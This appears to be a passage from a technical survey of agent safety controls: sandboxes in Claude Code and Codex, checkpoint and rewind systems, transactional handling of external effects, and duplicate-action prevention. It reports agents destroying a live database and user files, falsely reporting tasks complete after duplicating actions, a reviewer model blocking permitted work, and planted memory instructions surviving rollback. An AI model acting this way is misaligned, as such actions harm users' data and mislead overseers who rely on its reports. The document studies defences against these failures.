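The operator needs no rule against deleting a database, because the agent has no way to express that request. Each operation also has a type that determines how to recover if a plan fails halfway. For example, the system can repeat a restart, and can reverse the addition of three copies by removing three. An operator adding an eighth operation has to supply the same information for it.

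A small trusted program, which Bindschaedler calls a microkernel, checks each plan before running it. Among other things, it verifies that the plan targets only services that an algorithm has linked to the fault using records of recent requests. When the microkernel rejects a plan, it returns the specific reason, and the agent can revise the plan up to three times.

Bindschaedler counted a repair as harmful if it worsened response times or error rates by more than 10% for more than 30 seconds. In live tests on a small application, an agent with unrestricted command tools caused harm in 90% of 30 incidents. Agents limited to the seven operations caused no harm in 30 incidents, or in another 50 when a second agent reviewed the plans. The 95% confidence interval for the 30 incidents without harm extends to a harm rate of 12%.

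The simulations provide weaker support for the typed operations. Across 100 simulated incidents per design, harm fell from 77% with unrestricted tools to 24% with the seven operations, and then to 4% when the reviewing agent was added. Evidently, a permitted restart can still cause harm. The last reduction came from a language model's judgement, although Bindschaedler presents the agents as untrusted and attributes safety to the operations and the microkernel. The simulation assumed worst-case spread through the most connected services, so 24% may be too high. Harm could also be higher than simulated, because incomplete request records can hide dependencies from the algorithm that sets the scope. The agents ran on GPT-4, and a current model might do less harm with unrestricted tools.

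### Isolation beneath the agent

A small pilot on computer networks suggests that damage can depend more on the underlying system than on the agent's interface. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) gave the same agent different interfaces to an emulated network of about 25 machines, which carried services for many customers. One interface was a raw command line. Another accepted only configuration commands and kept a snapshot the agent could restore. A variant of that interface also blocked specific destructive commands. Through the most abstract interface, the agent submitted a typed request for a service, which other software applied as a transaction and undid if validation failed.

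The interface strongly affected whether the agent finished its work. When making a set of changes to a customer's live 25-site network, the agent failed in all six runs with the command line and succeeded in all six with typed requests. In 20 attempts per interface to connect a new customer, it succeeded 4 times with the command line, 7 times with the restricted commands and 11 times with the extra blocks. Bracciale and colleagues then injected faults such as lost data packets, with four runs per interface. The agent succeeded in all four runs with typed requests and in none with the command line.

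Yet no run on any interface damaged another customer's service. Bracciale and colleagues attribute this to the network, which kept each customer's routes in a separate table, so a mistake made for one customer could not spread to another. They also note that struggling agents abandoned the task instead of forcing a change.

The command line had only 30 runs, too few to establish that it is safe. By the rule of thumb that Bracciale and colleagues use, zero events in n runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, so the damage rate could be as high as 10%. The pilot also never removed the isolation, so it can't separate the effect of isolation from the agents' tendency to give up. The isolation explanation does fit Bindschaedler's result, where services depended directly on one another and an unrestricted agent usually did harm. But the two studies used different tasks and definitions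 of harm, so the comparison is only suggestive. Separate routing tables would not protect something that all customers share, such as a common set of firewall rules, and in that case limiting the agent's commands might well determine whether any customer is harmed.

### The settings in current coding agents

Developers of coding agents combine several of these layers. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, which covers Codex, describe different defaults for an agent running on the user's own computer.

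| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user enables it | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Current workspace, including temporary folders |
| Network access from the sandbox | No approved sites at first; each new site needs approval | Off; a command that needs it requires approval |
| A command that the sandbox blocks | The agent may retry it outside, subject to the permission settings | The agent asks to run it outside |

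Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow permission rules instead, so hiding a file from the sandbox does not stop the file-reading tool from opening it. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Deny rules hold even in the mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*.

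Sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, including files that contain credentials, unless the user lists those files as off-limits. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands outside the sandbox unless the user has told it to exit instead. Anyone who intends to rely on the sandbox should run the test commands Anthropic provides to check that it is working.

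OpenAI's Codex has three sandbox modes, which limit the agent to inspecting files, let it edit and run commands within the workspace, or give it full access with no sandbox. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. By default the request goes to the user, but the user can have a second AI agent review it instead, and that agent denies requests it rates as critical risks. If the review crashes or times out, the action doesn't run. The reviewing agent can misjudge a request, but it handles only actions that already need approval, and the sandbox confines the rest. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex Safely*, the company rules out full-access mode for its own use and requires approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar site.

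Both products also stop sandboxed commands from rewriting the agent's own settings, since a command that did so might widen its own permissions. They differ over .git, the folder where the version-control program Git stores a project's earlier versions. Codex makes the whole folder read-only in its default mode. Claude Code protects only a few parts of it, so a sandboxed agent can save new versions of its work but can also change the stored history.

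When Codex starts in a folder under version control, it recommends letting the agent edit files without asking. In any other folder, it recommends read-only access, presumably because the user would have no easy way to undo a bad edit.

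## Saving and restoring the agent's working state

Version control lets a user reverse a bad edit, but it records only files. An agent also installs packages, starts background programs, changes databases and builds up a conversation that shapes its next decision. If a checkpoint omits one of these, restoring the checkpoint can produce a mix of old and new state that never existed during the original work.

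### What a checkpoint has to contain

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files removes the report but leaves the database changes in place. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a running program holds parts of its files in memory, so if only the files are restored, the program continues with contents that are no longer on the disk.

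The agent's context also has to match the restored files. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes "a" to a file and then appends "b", so the file reads "ab". If the system crashes and the recovery brings back the file from after the second step but the agent's memory from before it, the agent appends "b" again and the file reads "abb".

Wu and colleagues measured how often an incomplete checkpoint causes a task to fail. For each of three agents, they took 100 tasks the agent had already solved, replayed its recorded actions, crashed the sandbox once at a random point and restored it. The table gives the share of tasks that still ended correctly.

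| What the checkpoint held | Claude Code, command-line tasks | iFlow, command-line tasks | SWE-agent, software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Files and running processes, with the conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Saving files was enough for the software repairs because the test checked only the final code. The command-line tasks often depended on a program that had to stay running, and a file checkpoint did not save running programs.

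A replayed agent can't adapt to what it finds after a crash, so Wu and colleagues also ran a smaller test with a live model. With only the conversation restored, the success rate rose from 6% under replay to 28% with the live agent, which could redo some of the missing work. With both the conversation and files restored, the rate fell from 48% under replay to 34% with the live agent. The live agent sometimes noticed that something was missing and tried to repair it, which disrupted the run further.

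### How fast the methods are and what they store

A file-system snapshot preserves the files on a disk as they stood at one moment. It usually relies on copy-on-write, where the system leaves the saved data in place and writes later changes elsewhere, so saving involves almost no copying. A process snapshot records a running program's memory and open files; CRIU is the standard Linux tool for it. A virtual-machine snapshot records the memory of a whole simulated computer. Database servers usually combine periodic backups with a log of every later change. To recover, the server loads a backup and replays the log up to a chosen moment.

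The times below come from Dong and colleagues. The ranges are rough, and the single values are averages from their tests.

| Method | What it restores | Time to save | Time to restore | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git working copy | Files | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Grows with the number of files |
| File-system snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | Files | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s | Low |
| Process snapshot (CRIU) | Running programs | 0.35 s | 0.10 s | Grows with the memory that changed |
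| Virtual-machine snapshot (Firecracker) | Running programs; the disk needs its own snapshot | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | Grows with the size of the machine |
| DeltaBox | The task's files and the agent's processes | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Changed file blocks, plus memory for suspended processes |
| Database backup and log | Database contents | Continuous | Depends on the size of the backup and the log | Full backups plus every logged change |

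DeltaBox is fast because an agent changes little at each step. In the runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, the average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. When the agent finishes an action, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of file changes and puts an empty layer on top. It also makes a suspended copy of the agent's process, which takes about 9 milliseconds because the copy initially shares its memory with the original. This all happens while the agent waits for the language model's next response, so the agent loses no time. To restore, DeltaBox switches back to the old layers and starts a new process from the suspended copy, which takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. If it has discarded the suspended copy to free memory, it rebuilds the process from disk in about 9 milliseconds.

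Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox for tree search, in which an agent tries many paths and keeps returning to earlier points. Their runs averaged 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. Two commercial-style sandboxes that save whole virtual machines spent 41.5% and 46.3% of their running time saving and restoring, while DeltaBox spent 1–2%. An operator who restores a system once after an accident would hardly notice whether it took two milliseconds or half a second. The time each save takes matters more, because the agent saves throughout the job even if nothing goes wrong. Unlike a virtual-machine snapshot, DeltaBox doesn't save files outside the task's own folder.

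Saving an agent's state becomes slow when many agents share a machine. Wu and colleagues found that file snapshots took at most 22 milliseconds under heavy load, but process snapshots took 1.3 seconds for 16 processes of 128 MB saved at once and 47 seconds for 64 processes of 1 GB. Saving everything after every turn did not measurably slow Claude Code with 16 sandboxes on one server, but with 96, the median task took 476 seconds instead of 126. Restarting crashed tasks from the beginning would have been faster, at 201 seconds.

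Their system, Crab, avoids most of this by saving only when something has changed. About 60% of the tool calls in their records were shell commands, and it is hard to tell from a command's text what it will change, as with the test script that would have emptied a production table. Crab therefore monitors the requests that programs make to the operating system and works out what remains changed at the end of each turn, ignoring temporary processes that have already exited. For Claude Code, 87% of turns needed no checkpoint, 5% needed only files saved and 8% needed everything saved. In a test on 2,063 turns that the researchers labelled by hand, Crab missed no changes and reported a change that wasn't there in 2.3% of the turns without file changes. A false report matters much less than a missed change, because an unnecessary file snapshot takes a few hundredths of a second, while a missed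 change can ruin a recovery. Even with one crash per task, Crab stayed within 1.9% of the time of an undisturbed run.

Frequent checkpoints also take up space. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, warns users of its Hawk software that storage grows with the number of test runs multiplied by the number of snapshots and the size of each. A hundred runs with 40 snapshots of 50 MB each would fill 200 GB. DeltaBox's suspended processes occupy memory instead, and without clean-up its memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. Dong and colleagues keep memory use flat by deleting checkpoints the search can no longer reach and by not saving checkpoints for steps that only read files. The agent must repeat those steps after a restore.

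None of these sandbox checkpoints includes a database on another company's servers. Planarian, a system by Guo and colleagues, places a proxy between the agent and such a database. The proxy saves the original values of only the rows the agent changes, in the same transaction that changes them, and a rollback writes those values back. On Guo and colleagues' administration tasks, the proxy and local snapshots together added 1–3% to completion time. A rollback can't undo database changes that bypass the proxy.

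### What is lost between the checkpoint and the failure

The work that a rollback discards has two parts, one from before the mistake and one from after it. Let t_c be the time of the checkpoint, t_m the time of the mistake and t_d the time when somebody discovers it. The checkpoint must be older than the mistake, so the stretch of work at risk is

t_d − t_c = (t_m − t_c) + (t_d − t_m).

Suppose a company backs up its database at 02:00, an agent corrupts it at 11:00, and an employee notices at 15:00. Thirteen hours of changes are at risk, nine from before the mistake and four from after it. Hourly checkpoints would cut the nine hours to at most one, but only faster detection can reduce the other four.

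A crash is simpler because the system usually detects it at once. For example, Inspect, a framework for testing AI models from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can save a checkpoint every three turns. A retry resumes from the latest completed checkpoint, so a crash loses at most about three turns of work. Because a crash can interrupt the saving itself, the retry doesn't use half-written checkpoints, and neither does recovery in Crab.

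In July 2026, an AI agent destroyed a database that its owner could restore only in part. Antipov (2026) reported the case for the Russian site SecurityLab in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The headline quotes the agent's message to its user: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to compare two versions of the structure. Prisma needs a scratch database for this comparison and empties it first. The agent gave it the address of the live database, so Prisma emptied that instead.

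Prisma reset all 22 tables, removing users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It rebuilt the database structure from outdated files that didn't include two of the tables, so those two disappeared completely. Backups and copies elsewhere restored much of the content, but the developer still had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

The details come from the developer's own Reddit post. Antipov does not say how old the backups were, so it is unclear how much of the lost data was created after the last backup and how much had never been included in one. A checkpoint of the project folder would not have restored any of the data, because it was stored at Supabase. Planarian's proxy would probably have missed the agent's actions too, because the agent reached the database through a shell command.

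### AgentRewind

Agents often try to undo their mistakes by hand, which can be slow. In one successful run that Wu and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.6 spent 31% of its time on six attempts to clean up after itself, including about three minutes stuck on a program it couldn't stop. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a command that returns it to an earlier decision.

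AgentRewind saves a checkpoint each time the language model makes a decision:

d_t = (c_t, s_t).

Here c_t is the agent's context at step t, meaning its instructions and everything it has written and read so far, and s_t is the state of the files in its workspace. Both come from the same moment, so they match. AgentRewind stores the files in its own Git repository outside the workspace, so it doesn't interfere with any repository that belongs to the task.

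When an agent concludes that its current approach won't work, it goes through four steps:

1. It requests a list of up to 80 earlier checkpoints. Each entry summarises what the agent did next and which files changed.
2. It chooses a checkpoint k and writes a note m about the failed attempt, such as which assumption turned out to be wrong and what to try instead.
3. AgentRewind returns the files to s_k and the context to c_k. It then adds m and all earlier notes to the restored context.
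4. The model makes a new decision from that point. AgentRewind takes earlier responses and results from its log, so no earlier command runs a second time.

The note is the only thing the agent keeps from the abandoned attempt.

#### Tests against three alternatives

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, 82 engineering tasks they adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements, which a hidden program checks in a fixed order. Whenever the agent submits its work, the program describes the first requirement that fails. The agent can resubmit any number of times, but the run ends if the same requirement is the first to fail in five consecutive submissions.

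They compared AgentRewind with three other strategies. "Continue" lets the agent keep working from its current state. "Restart" resets the workspace after each failure and gives the agent a record of what went wrong. "Safety Review" adds to Continue a second, small AI model, AgentDoG, which examines every proposed action and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

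| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety Review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind beats Continue by 25.6 percentage points, but Restart achieves 15.8 of those points without any intermediate checkpoints. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving a damaged workspace with some knowledge of what went wrong. With the smaller model, AgentRewind's lead over Restart could be chance, since it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.10). AgentRewind helped little on the shortest third of tasks and much more on the longer ones. It also raised success rates with two other harnesses, from 58.5% to 81.7% and from 67.1% to 82.9%.

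The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that Zhuang and colleagues did not design. Success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%, or about four more tasks. Restart succeeded on 70.8% of tasks, fewer than Continue.

One MettleBench run shows how a restart can discard useful work. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical images and then build a catalogue, leaving six deliberately broken test files untouched. The main danger under all three strategies was the catalogue program, which overwrote the broken files if the agent chose the wrong setting. Under Continue, the agent made that mistake and could not recreate the original files exactly, so it met 9 of 10 requirements. Restart restored the files but discarded the completed repairs each time, and the agent met 8 requirements after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake but met all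 10 requirements, because it returned to just before the mistake and kept both the repairs and a note about the setting.

To test recovery more directly, Zhuang and colleagues collected 50 runs that had failed under Continue. They made two identical copies of each and told the agent in both to try a different approach. Agents completed 30% of the tasks with AgentRewind and 8% without it.

#### Partial rollback can be worse than none

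Zhuang and colleagues also removed each part of AgentRewind in turn, using GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note from the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| No rewinding at all (Continue) | 62.2% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than never rewinding. One rewinds the context but not the files, so the agent has no record of changes that are still on the disk, much like the agent that wrote "abb". The other rewinds without leaving a note, so the agent has no record of its mistake and may well repeat it. Restoring the files and keeping the full context did slightly better than Continue, though the context still described work that no longer existed.

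#### The comparison with a blocking reviewer

Safety Review nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, from 62.2% to 34.1%, while the smaller model's rate barely changed. False denials are a likely cause, because many of the tasks require destructive steps, such as rewriting a repository's history to remove leaked passwords. The reviewer also blocked an action whenever the reviewer itself crashed or gave an unreadable answer. Some of its refusals look correct, though, including one that came when the agent was about to rewrite a reference file it had been told to leave alone.

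This is evidence against having one small model review every action, but not against blocking in general. With Progent's rule-based checks, for example, agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without them. MettleBench also measures only whether the agent finishes, not whether the reviewer prevents harm, which is its purpose. The only damage that affects the score is to files that AgentRewind can restore.

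#### What AgentRewind leaves out

AgentRewind restores only the workspace folder. It does not undo network requests or calls to outside services, or restore the state of running programs. Even within the folder, it skips files that hold passwords and other secrets by design, so if an agent overwrites one, the original is not restored. If the workspace is a Git repository, a rollback returns the files to their earlier contents but does not undo the agent's changes to the Git history. Only two of the 82 tasks used a Git repository as the workspace, but this is common in ordinary programming.

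The results also depend on MettleBench's hidden program, which reports after every submission whether the agent has succeeded and, if not, what is wrong. Few real projects have such a reliable test, and an agent that believes its damaged work is correct has no reason to rewind.

### What the rewind features in products restore

Rewind features in coding assistants generally restore less than the research systems do. According to Wu and colleagues, those in products such as Claude Code restore the conversation and file edits but miss installed packages, background programs and files that shell commands have changed. The last omission matters because shell commands were the most common kind of tool call in the researchers' records. A user who rewinds after the agent has run a clean-up script may get back the earlier conversation but not the files the script deleted. Replit's checkpoints, which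 include the database, are an exception.

Toolkits for building agents have similar limits, and *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit returns one session to an earlier request but doesn't restore application or user data shared across sessions, or any outside system. OpenAI's Agents SDK lets a developer remove recent items from the conversation history. Removing a message doesn't reverse the action it describes, so a developer who uses this feature to undo an agent's actions could create the same mismatch that hurt the incomplete versions of AgentRewind.

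ChronoMem adds rollback for an agent's long-term memory, the facts it carries from one session to the next. Each time the agent stores something, ChronoMem saves a new version of the entire memory with a short description of what changed. A user can restore a version by its number or ask in ordinary language, for example to forget everything since a change of address. For a request in ordinary language, ChronoMem searches the descriptions and restores the version that matches best. The agent can then read only what was in memory at that point.

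Restoring the whole memory keeps its contents consistent, but deletes true facts that the agent learned after the save. If an agent stores a wrong address on Monday and a user's allergy on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's memory removes both. Google's Vertex AI service keeps a separate history for each stored item, which would let a user correct the address and keep the allergy. But the user must first know which items are wrong, which is difficult if an attacker has planted several or the agent has drawn further conclusions from one of them.

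ChronoMem is designed to make the agent behave as if the later events had never happened, whereas AgentRewind gives the agent a note about them. The note is useful after the agent's own mistake, and GPT-5.4 completed over a third fewer tasks without it. After an attack, however, the note could carry the planted instruction into the restored state, because the agent writes it while the attacker's text is still in its context.

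## Undoing effects outside the working environment

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo an email or payment that the agent has already sent. The operator can either delay such an action until the rest of the job has succeeded, or let it run and offset it later if something goes wrong. The choice depends on the kind of effect.

### Classes of effect

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between agents and their tools and handles each kind of effect differently. The paper classifies effects by whether another action can undo them and whether the software can delay them, which gives five classes, including one for actions that change nothing.

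| Class | Example | What happens if the job fails |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Looking up flight times | Nothing needs undoing |
| Bufferable: the software can store the change and apply it later | Saving an itinerary to a local file | The software discards the stored change |
| Reversible: the change takes effect at once, and another action restores the earlier state | Updating a database record | The software writes the old value back |
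| Reversible at a cost: another action offsets the change but leaves something behind | Reserving a hotel room that has a cancellation fee | The software cancels the room, and somebody pays the fee |
| Irreversible: no later action can recall the effect | Sending a confirmation email | The software has held the email back, so it never leaves |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classes an action as reversible only if the earlier state is fully recorded, that state can be restored with existing authority and without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first condition. Deleting a public post doesn't undo it if somebody has already read it.

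Researchers disagree about how to classify some common actions. Mohammadi and colleagues treat a sent email as irreversible, whereas Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, count it as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Either can be right, because the classification depends on the email's content as well as on the tool that sends it. A correction repairs an email with the wrong meeting time but does little for one that contained the company's salary list.

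Whether an effect can be undone can also depend on the software. Waghmare and Sufi typed unsaved text into a plain text box, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored the text, but Safari did not. All three lost text typed in a rich text editor.

They also drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to software. They labelled 333 as changing nothing and 115 of the other 203 as irreversible. MCP's own hints let developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but not indicate that a refund or cancellation is available. The labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse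 it.

### How Atomix handles a travel booking

In Mohammadi and colleagues' main example, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. The traveller needs all of the bookings or none, so Atomix treats the four actions as one transaction. For each tool, a programmer has written a short adapter that names the resources a call affects, its effect class and how to undo it. The booking then goes through these steps:

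1. The agent makes the three reservations. They run at once, and the agent receives the providers' real confirmations.
2. The agent calls the email tool. Atomix stores the call and tells the agent that the email is in a queue.
3. Once no calls are still running, the program that coordinates the agent closes, or "seals", the transaction. If a new read or effect arrives after that, Atomix rejects it and aborts the transaction.
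4. Atomix waits for earlier work on the same resources to finish.
5. Atomix commits the transaction. It sends the email and accepts the reservations as final.

If the car rental fails, Atomix aborts instead. It discards the email and cancels each of the other reservations before any reservation it depended on.

The wait in step 4 matters when several agents share resources. Atomix numbers work in order, and e(T) is the highest number among the reads and effects in transaction T. For each resource r, a counter called frontier(r) shows how far work on it has settled. The counter may reach a number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches r has finished. T can commit only if

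frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed.

Suppose the booking is transaction 12, and another agent's transaction, number 11, is changing the same hotel reservation. The hotel's counter can't pass 11 until that transaction ends, so the booking waits and the email stays in the queue. If transaction 11 changes something the booking had read, Atomix aborts the booking and retries it with the new information. Transactions that involve other hotels don't have to wait.

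Holding an action back works only if the agent can continue without its result. If the agent needs a hotel to answer a question by email, it can't leave that email in the queue until the end. The operator would have to end the transaction when the agent sends the question, and accept that the email can't be recalled if the trip is later cancelled.

A transaction with two irreversible actions can also fail halfway. Atomix releases them one after the other, so the confirmation to the traveller may go out before the notice to the employer fails. No software in Atomix's position can prevent this, because ordinary mail servers can't commit two messages together. Atomix retries the failed action and, if it still fails, stops and reports which action went through.

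### Tests of Atomix

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They injected faults at random, including tools that acted but returned an error, calls that arrived twice and cancellations that failed. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it and left no stray effects or duplicates.

When each call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix achieved clean success on 17 of 30 tasks (57%). Checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow and repeats the failed calls, succeeded on 16 of 30 (53%), so the two were statistically tied. The other six alternatives had clean success rates between 0% and 7%. Atomix and checkpoint replay were also statistically tied in a larger comparison at a 10% fault rate, with 67 and 61 successes respectively in 114 runs each. Atomix completed only 6 of 10 tasks when there were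 no faults, so the model itself probably caused many of the failures.

Atomix's advantage over the other methods varied by task. A method that combined locks with a log of changes reached only 3% on the shop tasks at the 30% fault rate, but 48% on website tasks, where Atomix reached 57%. The website tests used GPT-5, and a set of desktop tests used Claude Sonnet 4. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle faults better on their own. The researchers also wrote their own simplified versions of the competing methods within their test program.

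Checkpoint replay did much worse when the job included an email. The tests covered five situations in which an email should not go out, such as a failed tool or an abandoned plan, and ran each 100 times.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Separate try, confirm and cancel steps for each tool | 0 |
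| Locks, a change log and a check before sending | 0 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

In a matching set of trials, every method sent all 500 valid emails, so Atomix did not get its zero by blocking legitimate messages. Compensation did badly because it ran after the email had been sent, and checkpoint replay did badly because it repeated calls. Two older techniques matched Atomix once a programmer had adapted them to the email tool. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix takes less work, since it needs about 17 lines of code per tool and the other two need roughly 30 and 50.

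The adapters are the weak point. In separate tests of 200 trials each, 17 irreversible effects escaped when an adapter had the wrong effect class, 35 escaped when it had no cancellation routine, and 66 conflicts occurred when it named too few resources. Naming too many resources only slowed the work down. Since Sufi's ratings matched the draft labels for only about half of the tools, a large set of adapters will probably contain some mistakes.

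Atomix also doesn't check whether an action is a good idea. On its own, it would send a confirmation with the wrong dates as long as every booking went through. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid transactions, but none after the researchers added a separate check before the commit. *Cordon* (2026) similarly separates local changes from external effects, but before releasing an effect, it also checks whether the agent has authority for it and whether it rests on valid information.

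### Duplicate actions after a restore

Many services guard against repeated requests with an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to an action. If a bank receives two transfer requests with the same key, it carries out only one. This works if the sender reuses the key, which ordinary programs do reliably but a language model may not.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to a man named Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, completes the transfer, and then crashes. The harness restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored conversation doesn't contain the reference number, so the agent makes up another when it tries again. The bank treats the request as a new transfer, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. Both payments look legitimate in the bank's records. Setting the model to its least random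 mode doesn't guarantee that it will produce the same number again, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

In a small experiment with simulated services, the researchers ran the open model Qwen3-32B in Claude Code. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate action, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The experiment shows that the fault is real but doesn't measure how often it occurs in practice.

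Zheng and colleagues also surveyed public reports about 12 agent frameworks and coding tools and found complaints of repeated or leftover effects for all of them. LangGraph users reported that tools ran again when a job resumed, CrewAI users reported emails going out twice, and n8n users reported repeated charges after a retry. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Some of the reports concern ordinary retries rather than restores, and popular products attract more reports, so the counts don't rank the products by safety.

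Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which would keep a log of irreversible actions outside the agent's checkpoint. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log, checking the amount and recipient but ignoring details such as reference numbers. If the request matched a completed action, ACRFence would return the recorded result without repeating the action. If the request differed in substance, ACRFence would block it until somebody explicitly started a new branch of work. It would also warn the agent about single-use approvals it had already used, because a restore can bring them back into its memory. Zheng and colleagues have not built the system, and they acknowledge that the language model could misjudge a request. A simpler defence against reused approvals is for the service to keep its own list of those already used. In their tests, a service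 that did so rejected every reused approval.

A simpler way to stop duplicates is for software to compute the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses

k = hash(agent, type of action, content, time window),

where a hash is a function that always turns the same input into the same short code. A restored agent that repeats the $500 transfer in the same time window produces the same key, so the bank can recognise it. But the key changes if the retry falls in the next window or the model words the payment description differently. If the user really does want to pay Bob $500 twice within one window, the second payment gets the same key and doesn't go through. A wider window prevents more duplicates and blocks more legitimate repeats.

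Agents can also duplicate actions without a restore. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 episodes where a request might time out after taking effect. The strongest models usually checked before retrying, and duplicated only 0.5% of actions when just the reply had been lost. But they duplicated 56% when the original request was still in transit, and 74% when the network had delivered a request twice.

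Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests if nobody knows how long a delay can last. The agent has to resend a lost request to finish the task. Until a late request arrives, every check gives the same result as if it were lost, so the agent resends it too, and both copies take effect. In Li's tests with unpredictable delays of up to two hours, software that waited as long as an hour before checking still left a duplicate in 16% of episodes. Allowing keys on every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4% across four models, with no waiting.

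The agents in Li's tests rarely changed a key between attempts, presumably because the first attempt was still in their context. A restore removes the first attempt from the context, so the key needs to be stored or computed outside the model. Operators also can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, because in 90% of the episodes with one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### What compensation leaves behind

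Where an action has already taken effect, the operator has to compensate for it. *Rollback on Failures*, a guide from Restate, which makes software for long-running jobs, shows the usual arrangement for another travel-booking agent. Each tool adds its cancellation to a list just before it makes the booking. If the job fails permanently, the program runs the listed cancellations in reverse order. Because the cancellation is listed first, it runs even if the booking went through but the reply never arrived. It may therefore run twice or for a booking that doesn't exist, so Restate advises developers to make both cases harmless.

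*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a cancellation is a new operation with its own permissions and ways of failing. When Mohammadi and colleagues made compensations fail at a rate of 30%, 43 of 600 transactions left effects behind. Atomix flagged all 43, but in a comparable run without its flagging system, it wrongly reported 36 transactions as clean.

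An agent's permissions may also expire before it needs to carry out the compensation. Short-lived credentials limit what a compromised agent can do, but an agent whose access expires after 60 minutes can't issue a refund the next morning. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found no work that tested whether an agent could still reverse a tool's effects after its authority had expired. An operator can avoid the problem by authorizing a separate service that keeps its access to carry out the compensation.

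Even a successful compensation can leave losses, such as a hotel's cancellation fee. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was without the money in the meantime. Information is harder to deal with because, as Vanlightly observes in *Remediation*, an email that somebody has read can't be unread. Other people and programs may also have acted on the mistake. If an agent publishes the wrong price and corrects it an hour later, the correction doesn't cancel the orders placed in between.

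Undoing an action can also damage work that other people did afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by restoring an agent's saved copy of a file after the agent had edited the file and another writer had then changed it. The restore erased the later change in all eight tests. A procedure that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and stopped without changing anything when they were on the same line. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that another writer had since added. This rollback still passed the strict test U(s_after) = s_before, because it returned the database exactly to its state before the agent acted. An undo routine therefore also has to check for later changes.

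The agent that caused the damage may be a poor choice to repair it. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and the moves destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to undo the moves, the agent searched for the files in the folder that had never existed. It could not repair the damage because it had misread the result of its own commands, and Vanlightly suggests that people or separate software may need to handle recovery.

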